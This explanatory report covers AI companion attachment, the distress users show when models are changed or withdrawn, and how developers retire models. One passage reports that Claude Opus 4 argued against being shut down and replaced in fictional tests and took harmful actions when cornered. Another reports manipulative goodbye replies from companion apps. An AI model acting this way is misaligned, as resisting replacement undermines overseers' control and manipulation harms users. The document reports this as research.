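OpenAI has had such a test for attachment since October 2025, when it added *emotional reliance* to its standard safety checks for new models. The test checks whether the model's replies encourage unhealthy attachment, and the company also tries to estimate how many of its users show signs of it. In one published example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

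On the first version of the test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 97.6% for the October version. OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low starting score and means neither figure applies to ordinary conversations. It also used the same written guides to train and test the model, so the gain may partly reflect how well the model learned the company's own definition of an acceptable reply.

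Human experts found a smaller improvement. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they judged that the October model gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. Across OpenAI's mental health tests, clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. A score close to 100% from an automated grader therefore suggests more certainty than the experts have.

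The newer tests use longer conversations. An AI plays a difficult but realistic user and responds to whatever the model says, and OpenAI scores every reply instead of just the last one. The table gives the results from the July 2026 system card.

| Model | Replies within the emotional reliance policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% |
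| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

Newer models aren't always better on this measure. Even at a score of 95.3%, a conversation with 20 replies from the model would contain about one violation on average, although these conversations are deliberately hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes stricter limits for users known or predicted to be under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

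Before a release, OpenAI also replays past ChatGPT conversations from people who allow this use of their data. It has the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation and labels the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used this method to predict that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The replayed conversations include people's actual histories, which tests with invented users lack. But OpenAI samples conversations rather than people, so someone with ten times as many chats is ten times as likely to appear. This is reasonable for estimating how many bad replies the model will write, but not how many people will receive them.

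All these tests judge what the model says. A model could pass every one and still become the centre of someone's life, because being kind, available and good at remembering things breaks no rule. To find out whether that is happening and whether it harms people, a developer would have to follow real users for months and ask about their sleep, friends and work, as well as whether they liked the last reply.

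## How much are users harmed when an AI is changed or withdrawn?

When a company changes or withdraws an AI, its users' posts on Reddit show more anxiety, stress and grief. The immediate rise is modest on average, but larger when the change stops people from continuing a relationship with the AI. Studies of these posts don't show how many people become ill or how they feel months later. Continuing to use the same AI may also harm some people, so losing it isn't always worse.

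### Nineteen changes on Reddit

The broadest evidence comes from Do and colleagues, who measured the reaction to 19 of the 30 changes in their catalogue. They excluded the other 11 because these had no clear start date or too little activity on Reddit. For each of the 19, they collected the posts and comments in forums devoted to the product, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. The total was about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums.

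They used software to look for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness in each one. The software had learned which words and short phrases are typical of forums such as r/anxiety and r/SuicideWatch. They used a separate word list, drawn from more than 50,000 posts in grief forums, to measure how positive and how emotionally intense people's language was. They then calculated a daily figure for each measure.

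What people write on Reddit also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a holiday or a disaster in the news, so the researchers followed three other communities over the same dates. They chose r/movies to track the general mood, r/mentalhealth for discussion of mental health, and r/alexa for discussion of a conversational device that isn't mainly a companion.

They analysed the data with an *interrupted time-series model*, which uses the period before an event to estimate what would have happened without it. Without the labels for individual events and days, its main equation is

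η = α₁ + α₂ + βt + λ·x + D(θ + ψt)

Here η is the expected level of, for example, anxious language on day t, with the change on day 0. The term α₁ is the platform's usual level, and α₂ is the difference between this event and others on the same platform. The term βt accounts for any trend that began before the change, such as users growing more anxious. The term λ·x adjusts for what people in the three comparison communities were writing that day.

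D is 0 before the change and 1 from day 0 onwards, so the last part of the equation matters only after the change. The researchers wanted to know the two numbers in that part, which are the immediate jump (θ) and the change in the daily trend afterwards (ψ).

The model estimates the jumps for all 19 events together, as variations around a shared average, so an event with erratic data has less influence on the result. It also allows the jump to depend on four features of an event: whether it removed or restricted something people needed for the relationship (relational discontinuity), whether it affected an especially vulnerable group, whether the company failed to explain it beforehand, and whether the company failed to offer practical help.

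For an event with an average mix of these features, the odds of anxious language rose by 10.1% (θ = 0.0966 on a logarithmic scale). The table lists the three kinds of distress that rose on average.

| Kind of language | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

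Grief-related language also intensified by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though the interval for that estimate includes zero too. The researchers found no clear average rise in depression or loneliness.

The odds are the number of posts that contain a sign of distress divided by the number that don't. If 2% (an invented figure) of a forum's posts had contained suicidal language before a change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%, or around two extra posts in every thousand. That is a small change in the forum as a whole but could be very serious for the people who wrote those posts.

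Do and colleagues report the rise in suicidal language even though its interval includes zero, because they accept a set of results if they expect no more than 5% of them to be in the wrong direction. By that standard, suicidal language probably did rise, but the data are compatible with anything from a very small fall to a rise of a quarter.

### Which changes upset people most

Two of the four features made a clear difference to the immediate reaction. The table shows how much higher the odds of each kind of language were after events with a given feature than after events without it, with 95% intervals in brackets. A dash means the researchers found no clear difference.

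| Kind of language | Relational discontinuity | No practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +45.6% (10% to 91%) | – |
| Loneliness | +35.2% (3% to 77%) | +49.2% (7% to 108%) |
| Stress | +12.3% (−1% to 28%) | – |
| Depression | +9.7% (−1% to 21%) | +7.7% (−3% to 19%) |

These percentages compare two kinds of event, so they don't mean that suicidal language rose by 45.6% whenever a relationship was cut off. If a milder change lowered the odds of suicidal language by 10%, for example, a change that cut off the relationship would raise them by about 31%.

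Practical help included tools for exporting conversations, temporary access to the old model, refunds and mental health resources, but not apologies or explanations. The loneliness result suggests that such help matters, but it can't show that help would have prevented the rise, because a company that lets users export their conversations may also treat them better in other ways or have users who are less attached.

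The comparisons also depend on few events. Of the 30 events in the full catalogue, only eight came with practical help and only eight left the relationship largely intact. The 19 events that the researchers analysed can therefore include at most eight of each kind, which helps explain why the intervals are so wide.

After changes that cut off a relationship, grief-related language became more intense but also more positive, although both intervals include zero. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, but people may have been sharing fond memories as they said goodbye. If so, counting positive words in a post is a poor measure of how the person who wrote it feels.

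Some of the distress seems to have faded quickly. Stress fell by about 0.4% a day after the average event, which would cancel the initial rise in about 15 days. The extra loneliness after changes without practical help shrank by about 3.8% a day, which would eliminate it in about 10 days. But people may have stopped writing about loneliness because they recovered, found another companion, or left the forum.

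Poor communication had no clear effect at first, but depressive language then grew about 1.4% a day faster than after changes the company had explained in advance, though the interval for this estimate also includes zero. The researchers found no clear difference for vulnerable groups such as children. This is weak evidence that children cope as well as adults, because the study covered so few events and many children don't post on Reddit.

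### What a rise in distressed posts can mean

The share of unhappy posts in a forum can rise even if no member feels worse, because unhappy people may start posting while contented people post as often as before. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, posts in its Reddit forums rose from 93 a day to 374, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Many of the extra posts probably came from people who had a complaint. Forum data can also understate distress, since someone who becomes too depressed to post disappears from the data.

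The software may also misclassify posts by grieving users. It was right about 90% of the time in earlier tests, but those tests used posts from other communities. A user who writes that a company "killed" a companion and that life feels empty is using words that also appear in forums about suicide. If such phrases become more common after a change, software that relies on words and short phrases could label some of these posts as suicidal.

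Because the catalogue leaves out updates that passed quietly, the average rise describes changes that caused trouble. An ordinary update probably upsets people less.

OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back within days, so the two weeks after its removal include both the loss and the relief of its return. The statistical model uses one start date for each event and doesn't estimate the effect of a reversal separately. The measured harm could therefore be smaller than if GPT-4o had stayed unavailable.

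Even a perfectly measured rise in suicidal language wouldn't show how many more people attempted suicide or needed treatment, because the researchers followed forums rather than individuals and posts are not diagnoses. Their results are still a good reason for a company to expect some users to be in serious distress after a change and to prepare for it.

### The Replika and ChatGPT posts

De Freitas and colleagues have done two analyses of individual updates. According to Boles, the newer one, part of their 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers 54,861 posts in Replika and ChatGPT forums from the 30 days before and after a major update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums after the removal of erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums after the launch of GPT-5.

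Posts that expressed sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, especially among Replika users. About 20% of the Replika posts about losing an attachment, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes in a review that people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to express poor mental health. Their attachment may have made the loss worse, or people with poor mental health may have become more attached in the first place.

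The older analysis, Study 3 of the team's earlier preprint, covers 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums in January and February 2023. The Replika half of the newer paper covers the same update, nearly the same weeks and probably many of the same posts, so the two analyses count as one piece of evidence about Replika. Only the ChatGPT half of the newer paper concerns a different event.

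The preprint and the newer paper disagree on how large the change was. The preprint's daily averages imply that negative posts rose by 13 percentage points, from about 25% to 38%. The newer paper finds the same level after the update but a much lower level before it, so its rise is 25 points. Both cover almost the same period before the update, which suggests that the researchers selected or classified posts differently. Both show a clear increase, but its size depends heavily on the method.

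In the preprint, the daily share of negative posts rose by about 11 points on average after the 2023 update removed erotic role-play. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022, and by four points after Replika released a feature called "Ask Replika" in June 2023. So neither the time of year nor the release of an update can easily explain the reaction to losing erotic role-play.

Negative posts don't always express distress. After the update, 321 posts mentioned "refund", compared with three before it. Only 63 contained a term from a list about mental health, compared with four before. The share of posts with such a term rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The newer paper's figure of 20% is much higher because it covers only posts in which someone described losing an attachment.

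The researchers also read 100 posts that had been automatically labelled as concerning serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, so automatic labels can overstate how many people are struggling. Of those 34 posts, 32 linked the struggle to changes the update made to the user's Replika.

The catalogue by Do and colleagues includes both the Replika update and the removal of GPT-4o, and their 19 events probably include them too. If so, some of these studies counted the same reactions in the same forums, so it is less impressive that all the studies found a rise in distress.

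### What happens to people who keep using an AI

To judge whether a change harmed someone, we also need to know what would have happened if they had kept the AI. In the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so we can't tell from the trial whether heavy use caused these outcomes.

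Trials that randomly assigned whether people used a companion, or how warm it was, have found less harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to Replika for three weeks with people who played word games, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of warm and cold versions also found no detectable effect on emotional or social health. These trials suggest that a few weeks with a companion is safe for most people, but participants have usually had little time to give up a hobby or lose touch with a friend.

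For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who continued tended to have lower wellbeing. The effect was tiny. Early use that was one standard deviation higher predicted later wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use.

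People who used chatbots more at the second survey also spent less time with others in person, which largely accounted for their lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that companions replace human company, but the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, together with chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone whose friends had moved away might have turned to a chatbot because they were already alone.

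Another problem is that heavy users and people whose wellbeing had been high at the start were less likely to return for the second survey. Contented heavy users, the best counterexamples to the researchers' conclusion, were therefore among the people most likely to be missing. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but they couldn't correct for any they hadn't measured.

The researchers also had no record of changes that Character.AI made to its models during the study, which ran from September 2024 to May 2026. If some participants felt worse because their companions had changed, the researchers would have counted that harm as an effect of long-term use.

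### What happens when people stop

An experiment that takes AI away from existing users comes closer to the experience of losing a retired model. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

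The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their emotional state and general wellbeing didn't improve significantly.

41.5% of respondents said their social lives had improved, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described a mixed or worse experience. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. Time spent working didn't change significantly.

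The benefit was greater for people with older accounts, but the time they usually spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference. Having an old account isn't the same as being attached, but the result counts against the idea that a break must be worst for the people who have used an AI longest.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about people who lose a companion. Its participants had agreed to stop in return for $40 a week and knew when they could start again, whereas the people who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 hadn't agreed to it and didn't know that the model would come back. Productivity was the most common use for 84% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The experiment also blocked nearly every alternative, but someone who loses one companion may replace it with another instead of making an extra call to a friend.

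The results suggest that ChatGPT users who complain about losing a model are not necessarily worse off without it, and some may spend more time with other people. Researchers would have to study attached users specifically to find out whether that group would benefit too.

### Evidence that companions help

Some people who lose an AI companion lose something that was good for them. In an experiment De Freitas describes, talking to a companion relieved loneliness each day over a week, but the benefits didn't build up from one day to the next. If the relief is real but short-lived, a person who loses the companion may quickly become as lonely as they would have been without it.

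There is also some evidence of longer benefits. In a six-week study, college students with a companion designed to support wellbeing improved more than those without one and felt more connected to their university. That design may explain the benefits, so an app built around romance or role-play might not have the same effect.

In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and people can be wrong about what saved them. But if even some of these users were right, withdrawing a companion without providing other help could put them in danger. An average effect on loneliness across hundreds of users wouldn't reveal this danger.

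The same product can also both help and harm users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined interviews with an analysis of companion users' Reddit posts. Interviewees said that companions validated their feelings and let them practise social situations, but the posts showed increases in several kinds of distress. People may have noticed the benefits but not other effects, or their lives may have been getting worse for reasons that also led them to seek a companion.

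### Why grief doesn't show whether the relationship was good

Suppose Anna and Ben lose the same AI companion on the same day. Anna had used it to prepare for difficult conversations with her family, and had started seeing them more often. Ben had stopped answering his friends' messages because he preferred talking to the companion. In the first week, both write that they can't cope. Software that measures distress would give them the same score, although the companion had been helping Anna and probably harming Ben.

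Distress at losing a companion shows only that the user relied on it, perhaps because it helped them, because it had replaced everything else, or both. A calm reaction doesn't show that the relationship was healthy, since the user may have already moved from a harmful companion to a similar one.

Calling users' distress *withdrawal*, as if they were giving up an addictive drug, assumes an answer to this question. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots. The studies did not establish that these bonds are true psychological attachments, which conflicts with De Freitas's view that AI companions meet the usual criteria for attachment. They also did not establish that the bonds are a distinct behavioural addiction, so researchers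 don't yet have good grounds for dismissing users' grief as a symptom of addiction.

De Freitas told Boles that attachment can give people security and make them more resilient, but that it also leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. He doesn't regard attachment as a problem in itself. On this view, a change can harm someone by ending a good relationship, and that harm doesn't mean they should never have become attached.

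It would be more informative to know whether Anna and Ben were seeing friends, sleeping and working a year before the loss and six months after it. If Ben is back in touch with his friends by then, his distress in the first week was real but probably worth it. If he has become more isolated, the company took away a poor source of support and nothing replaced it.

### Weighing the loss against continued use

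Knox and colleagues list a companion's vulnerability to being discontinued and its lack of a natural ending as two separate harmful traits. A companion can have both, so its users may suffer whether the company ends the relationship or it never ends. The paper offers hypotheses about these harms and doesn't measure which is greater.

The harm from losing an AI companion depends on both the grief and the effect the companion was having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grief adds 20 points of distress a day for two weeks, or 280 in total. If the companion had been adding one point a day by crowding out friends, keeping it would add 365 points over a year. Losing it would cause more total distress for about the first nine months, but keeping it would cause more after that. If the companion had instead been removing one point a day, losing it would add 645 points over the year, 280 from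 grief and 365 from the lost relief.

A two-week study would record the same 280 points in both cases. Most evidence about loss covers only two weeks or a month, while harm from continued use may take much longer to appear. Short studies therefore tend to make withdrawing a model look worse relative to keeping it than a year-long study would.

Averages also don't show the most serious outcomes. A few people may be at risk of suicide when an AI companion is withdrawn, while the families suing over GPT-4o say that continued conversations with the model led to deaths. Nobody has reliable estimates of either risk, so developers can't assume that leaving a model in place is safe or that a safety change will make every user safer.

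A company that has already decided to withdraw a model could provide some of the missing evidence by randomly choosing which consenting users lose access first and which keep it for another three months. Researchers could compare the two groups' sleep, mood, time with friends and use of other companions. They would need to keep in touch with people who left the product and offer help to anyone in crisis. Three months is a short time, but the study would compare people who lost the model with similar people who still had it, which none of the Reddit studies can do.

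## How should a developer retire a model that people are attached to?

Developers promise businesses months of notice before withdrawing a model, but people who talk to the same model in an app may get two weeks. Advance warning and practical help probably make the loss easier, though there is little evidence for either. No developer seems to have tested a planned farewell on attached users. Developers could instead keep the model available, which preserves people's choice but costs money and can leave a harmful model in use.

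### What developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI publish different commitments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice in the API | 60 days | Six months for generally available models, less for others |
| Access after retirement | Claude Opus 3, with no promise for other models | Some older models, for a limited time, for large organisations and schools |
| Model weights | Kept for at least as long as the company exists | No public commitment as of October 2026 |
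| Help for users | Advice on making a new model feel familiar | Settings for style, warmth and enthusiasm |

Anthropic's notice periods have shrunk to about the minimum. It announced Claude Opus 3's retirement 189 days ahead, but all six of its announcements since December 2025 gave 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out on November 9, 2026 and should stay available for at least a year. Google and Amazon set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run on their cloud services, so a model's dates can differ between services.

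OpenAI has given organisations more time than individuals to move off a retiring model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, until April 3, 2026, seven weeks after ordinary subscribers lost it. OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users* says these customers can also switch on some older models while they finish projects. Both measures help people who depend on a model for work, but ordinary subscribers who used the model as a companion got no extension.

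A recommended replacement may not last long either. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it pointed to improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, which was 26 days after it removed GPT-4o. Anyone who had rebuilt a companion on GPT-5.1 had to move again.

### Why Anthropic keeps old models' weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use. It gave four reasons for concern about retiring models, including that users lose models they value, that researchers lose the chance to study them, and that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Anthropic calls the concern about models' preferences its most speculative.

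The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to behave this way if real retirements give them less to object to. The commitments offer no evidence that keeping the weights has this effect. Anthropic could test it by running the same scenarios with and without a promise to keep the weights in the model's instructions.

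Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. In response, Anthropic wrote a protocol and published its advice for users. The company acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview. They are therefore weak evidence of stable preferences, but supporting users is a good idea regardless.

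Preserving a retired model's weights makes no immediate difference to an attached user, who still can't talk to the model. It does make a return possible, which may comfort some people and keep others waiting for years. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights also lasts only as long as the company exists.

### What happened to Claude Opus 3

On January 5, 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic still kept it in the Claude app for all paying users and offered API access on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose this model because it was interesting to study and many people loved its sensitive, playful manner.

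In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to post its essays there weekly for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them first. The essays may interest the model's admirers, but they don't preserve anyone's own relationship with Opus 3 as continued access does.

It also helps researchers, who can rerun old prompts and check claims about how later models differ. However, Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models, so people attached to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired in November 2026, couldn't count on it.

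### Does advance warning help?

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-six people interacted with an AI companion that then stopped either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned reported less loss (p = 0.011), with the biggest difference in sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that remained after statistical adjustments.

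The warning seemed to help people more if they had formed a stronger one-sided bond with the AI. It lowered loss by 1.55 standard deviations among them, compared with 0.81 among the others. But if the researchers split 26 people evenly by strength of bond and by warning, each figure compares only six or seven people with six or seven others. The difference could easily be due to chance. The study is also too small to support its conclusion that warnings have no commercial cost.

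Participants had only just met this companion, so the experiment can't show whether someone who has talked to a companion for a year needs two weeks' notice or six months. Evidence from real changes is less encouraging, since Do and colleagues found no clear immediate benefit from explaining a change beforehand. But they coded communication only as good or poor, which could hide a benefit from especially long or clear notice. They still recommend warning people, partly because of Kim and colleagues' result.

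Therapists usually plan the end of treatment with their clients, and Kelly (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, argues that developers of mental health chatbots should do something similar. Kelly cites a study in which clients who had agreed with their counsellor to stop felt prepared, while those whose counsellor had made the decision were more often disappointed and worried. Retiring a model is closer to the second case, even with generous notice, because users have no part in the decision.

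### More time with the old model

A developer can also keep an old model available for a while after introducing the new one. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, an option to return to the original companion reduced expected mourning when the new version was cold, but that option had no stated end date. A temporary option might give people time to adjust or just postpone the loss, and nobody seems to have tested which.

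Kelly recommends tapering, in which people gradually use the AI less before it disappears, with a longer taper for those at high risk. Character.AI did something like this in 2025, when it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before removing the feature for them. The ban still distressed some users, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether a sudden ban would have been worse.

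### Saving conversations and moving elsewhere

In Do and colleagues' study, practical help was associated with less loneliness. Such help can include tools for exporting conversations or moving to another service, but the study can't show which kind of help mattered.

Saved conversations and instructions don't include the model's own manner, so a companion rebuilt from them may seem incomplete. One person quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues "partially" recreated a lost companion on Google's Gemini.

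The same files can make it harder to stop trying to recreate the companion. The user who saw the companion "die again" had an excellent archive and kept loading old letters and adventures into new chats. An export is still worth offering, because people can lose years of their own writing without one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend an open, readable format, which lets someone keep the conversations as a record without loading them into another AI.

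Developers also have to decide what happens to unfinished chats. When OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on June 26, 2026, it let people use GPT-5.5 to continue their existing conversations. This is convenient for someone halfway through a report, but it means that someone with a companion gets replies from a different model in the middle of an old conversation. A developer could serve both kinds of user by keeping the chat readable and asking before the new model writes its first reply.

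### When the company itself is closing

Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that parents had spent several hundred dollars on the robot and had to explain to their children that a beloved companion was, in effect, dying.

Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told customers that Moxie would probably stop working "within days" but gave no date. The company said nobody could run Moxie without its servers. It offered no refunds and said its terms of service let it end the service without notice. It did include a letter to help parents talk to their children.

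Before Embodied closed its servers on January 30, 2025, it released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run their Moxie robots from home. The company's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update and follow a setup guide, and sent anyone with questions to Reddit because Embodied no longer had support staff. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* notes that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to complete the setup.

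*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examines Embodied's announcements and users' reactions online. It concludes that parents had to do the emotional, technical and explanatory work that would have been shared if the ending had been planned. OpenMoxie still let some families keep the robot running, which Embodied had first told them was impossible. More families could have used OpenMoxie if Embodied had built it while the company still had money and staff.

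People disagree about whether a service like this should have to continue. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 US adults a four-minute video of children upset by the shutdown and then asked for their views. Nearly as many supported continued service as opposed it. Supporters suggested robots that work offline, better funding or government guarantees, while opponents cited business realities and unhealthy dependence. The researchers had chosen clips that showed distress, so opposition might have been stronger without them.

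### Four principles for designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for endings and illustrate them with mock-up screens. The screens show the companion as a cloud, because people already expect clouds to disappear.

The first principle is to give users closure. Psychologists use the term *ambiguous loss* for a loss that people can't confirm, as when someone goes missing. A companion that still answers but seems different can feel like this, and users who think it might go back to how it was often keep trying to fix it. In the mock-ups, the companion therefore tells the user clearly that the relationship is ending, and the app shows what the user achieved during it.

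The second principle, restoration, comes from bereavement research suggesting that people cope best when they alternate between facing a loss and rebuilding their lives. After the ending, the app invites the user to start "a new story" and points out skills they have already used with friends and family.

The other two principles apply long before a model is retired. Under "practice", the app presents role-play as a rehearsal for real conversations, with a clear label and an exit button. Under "relatedness", it encourages the user to contact people they know and helps them write a message to a friend.

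Nobody has tested any of these screens on users. The researchers based the first principle partly on their finding that people who ended a relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily. But those people may already have been ready to leave, and a scripted ending might not help someone who isn't. One of them had made strict rules with another AI's help, including "no looking for a replacement character", and a company can't reproduce that determination with a farewell screen.

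Some of the designs could also backfire. In one, the app suggests ending the relationship after the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety. A user who wants to keep the companion would have a reason to hide progress from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that some people have no accepting friends or family to turn to, and that a companion may be the only place where they can safely discuss their gender or sexuality.

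Knox and colleagues consider giving companions a fixed lifespan from the start. They warn that attached users might object strongly and that programmed deaths have distressed children. Companies also have a commercial reason to let relationships continue indefinitely.

### What should a farewell say?

A model that improvises its own goodbye may make the loss worse for users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that over a third of replies to goodbyes in leading companion apps were manipulative. Those users were only leaving for the day, and a reply that begs someone to stay would be crueller when the company is about to switch the model off.

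Kelly suggests a short script that acknowledges the user's reliance on the AI, explains why the service is ending and points to other support. The AI can also help the user summarise what they have learned and plan how to cope afterwards. The approach borrows from therapy and hasn't been tested for retiring a companion, but it gives a developer something specific to try.

Knox and colleagues suggest that a positive story about what happens to the companion might reduce distress. A developer would have to be careful with such a story, because if users are told that their companion is living happily elsewhere, some will reasonably ask where it is and how they can reach it.

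### Should old models stay available permanently?

Kelly argues that developers of mental health chatbots should prefer keeping some form of access open over ending it, however well they plan the ending. The argument also applies to other models. Continued access lets people keep a relationship or a way of working that suits them, and nobody has to decide for them whether it is good for them.

The main practical objection to keeping old models is cost. Anthropic says its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps available. It lists 18 versions in service and 20 retired, so keeping them all would more than double the number it runs.

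Users could pay for an old model themselves, as Opus 3's users partly do by subscribing. If running one cost at least $100,000 a month, 5,000 users would each have to pay $20 a month, but 500 users would each have to pay $200. The last remaining users would also be the least able to give up the model when the price rose, so a developer that charged for access would need to limit how much it could charge them.

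Permanent access is hardest to justify when the model is harmful. Families suing OpenAI blame GPT-4o for relatives' deaths, and clinicians found that a later model gave fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm. Users can sincerely prefer a model that responds badly when they are in crisis. If the developer published the weights, as some campaigners want, it also could not withdraw the model after discovering a serious fault.

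A developer can preserve a retired model's weights and let approved researchers use the model without keeping it in a public app. The argument for keeping it in the app therefore has to rest on users' choice and welfare.

Removing a harmful model quickly protects people, but it can cause acute distress, including in people who were coping well. A developer can reduce this conflict by closing the model to new users first, which stops more people from becoming attached and gives existing users time to leave. If the model is putting people in immediate danger, though, the developer has to remove it even if some users aren't ready.

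### Does bringing a model back encourage more protest?

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the August 2025 protests, so a user could reasonably conclude that enough anger would save it again. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' finding about repeated repairs suggests that people who think an ending is negotiable may also put off adjusting to it.

The GPT-4o campaign doesn't settle the question. People protested again in February 2026, but they had lost the same model again and might have protested anyway. The main petition also predates the first removal, and the campaign has continued even though OpenAI hasn't restored the model a second time. A proper test would need to compare several retirements, only some of which the company reversed.

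Bringing GPT-4o back was still a reasonable way to correct a removal that had given most users almost no notice, but bringing it back without an end date was a mistake. Altman had tied the model's future to how many people used it, so attached users had a reason to use it as much as possible. A company that restores a model can announce the new retirement date at the same time.

Anthropic made its exception for Opus 3 as part of the retirement, which is better than waiting for an outcry. But affection for the model was one of Anthropic's reasons, so people attached to other models may still conclude that public devotion helps. Published criteria for exceptions, such as research value, safety and the number of paying users, would give them a clearer idea of what to expect.

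### A retirement plan

Suppose a developer wants to retire a model called Alder. Two thousand businesses use it through the API, and 50,000 people choose it in the chat app. The developer surveys a random sample of the 50,000 and estimates that 5,000 would grieve for it. Safety tests have found no serious problem.

| Time before shutdown | Businesses | People using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | An email gives the date and a recommended replacement | A notice gives the same date and the reason, and Alder closes to new users |
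| Five months | They test the replacement on their own work | They can try the replacement in a separate chat |
| Three months | They report tasks that the replacement can't do | They can download conversations, memories and instructions |
| One month | The developer switches Alder off for an hour to expose forgotten uses | The app sends a reminder and offers an optional farewell guide |
| Shutdown | Requests return an error that names the replacement | Old chats stay readable, and no new model replies in them without permission |

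Alder retires on the same date for both groups because the developer has to run it for businesses until then anyway. Keeping it in the app until that date adds mainly the cost of those users' conversations. OpenAI, by contrast, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT long before it removed some versions from the API, although the version closest to ChatGPT's left the API in the same month as the ChatGPT removal.

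In the first notice, the developer also states what could change the date. For example, it might promise to delay the shutdown if the replacement fails a published test of its ability to do the businesses' work, or to bring the date forward if it discovers a serious safety fault. It also states that petitions and increased use won't change the date. Until the shutdown, the developer changes Alder's behaviour only to make safety fixes, so that users don't spend the last months wondering whether the companion has already gone.

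The developer tests a few hundred sample goodbyes before sending the one-month reminder. Reviewers look for replies that beg the user to stay, describe Alder as dying in pain or promise that it will live on inside the replacement. The farewell guide suggests saving favourite conversations, choosing a time for the last one and telling a friend about it. Anyone who mentions suicide gets crisis support immediately, even if they haven't opened the guide.

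After the shutdown, the developer keeps Alder's weights and lets researchers apply to use the model. It tells users this in the notice from the beginning and says it has no plan to bring the model back to the app.

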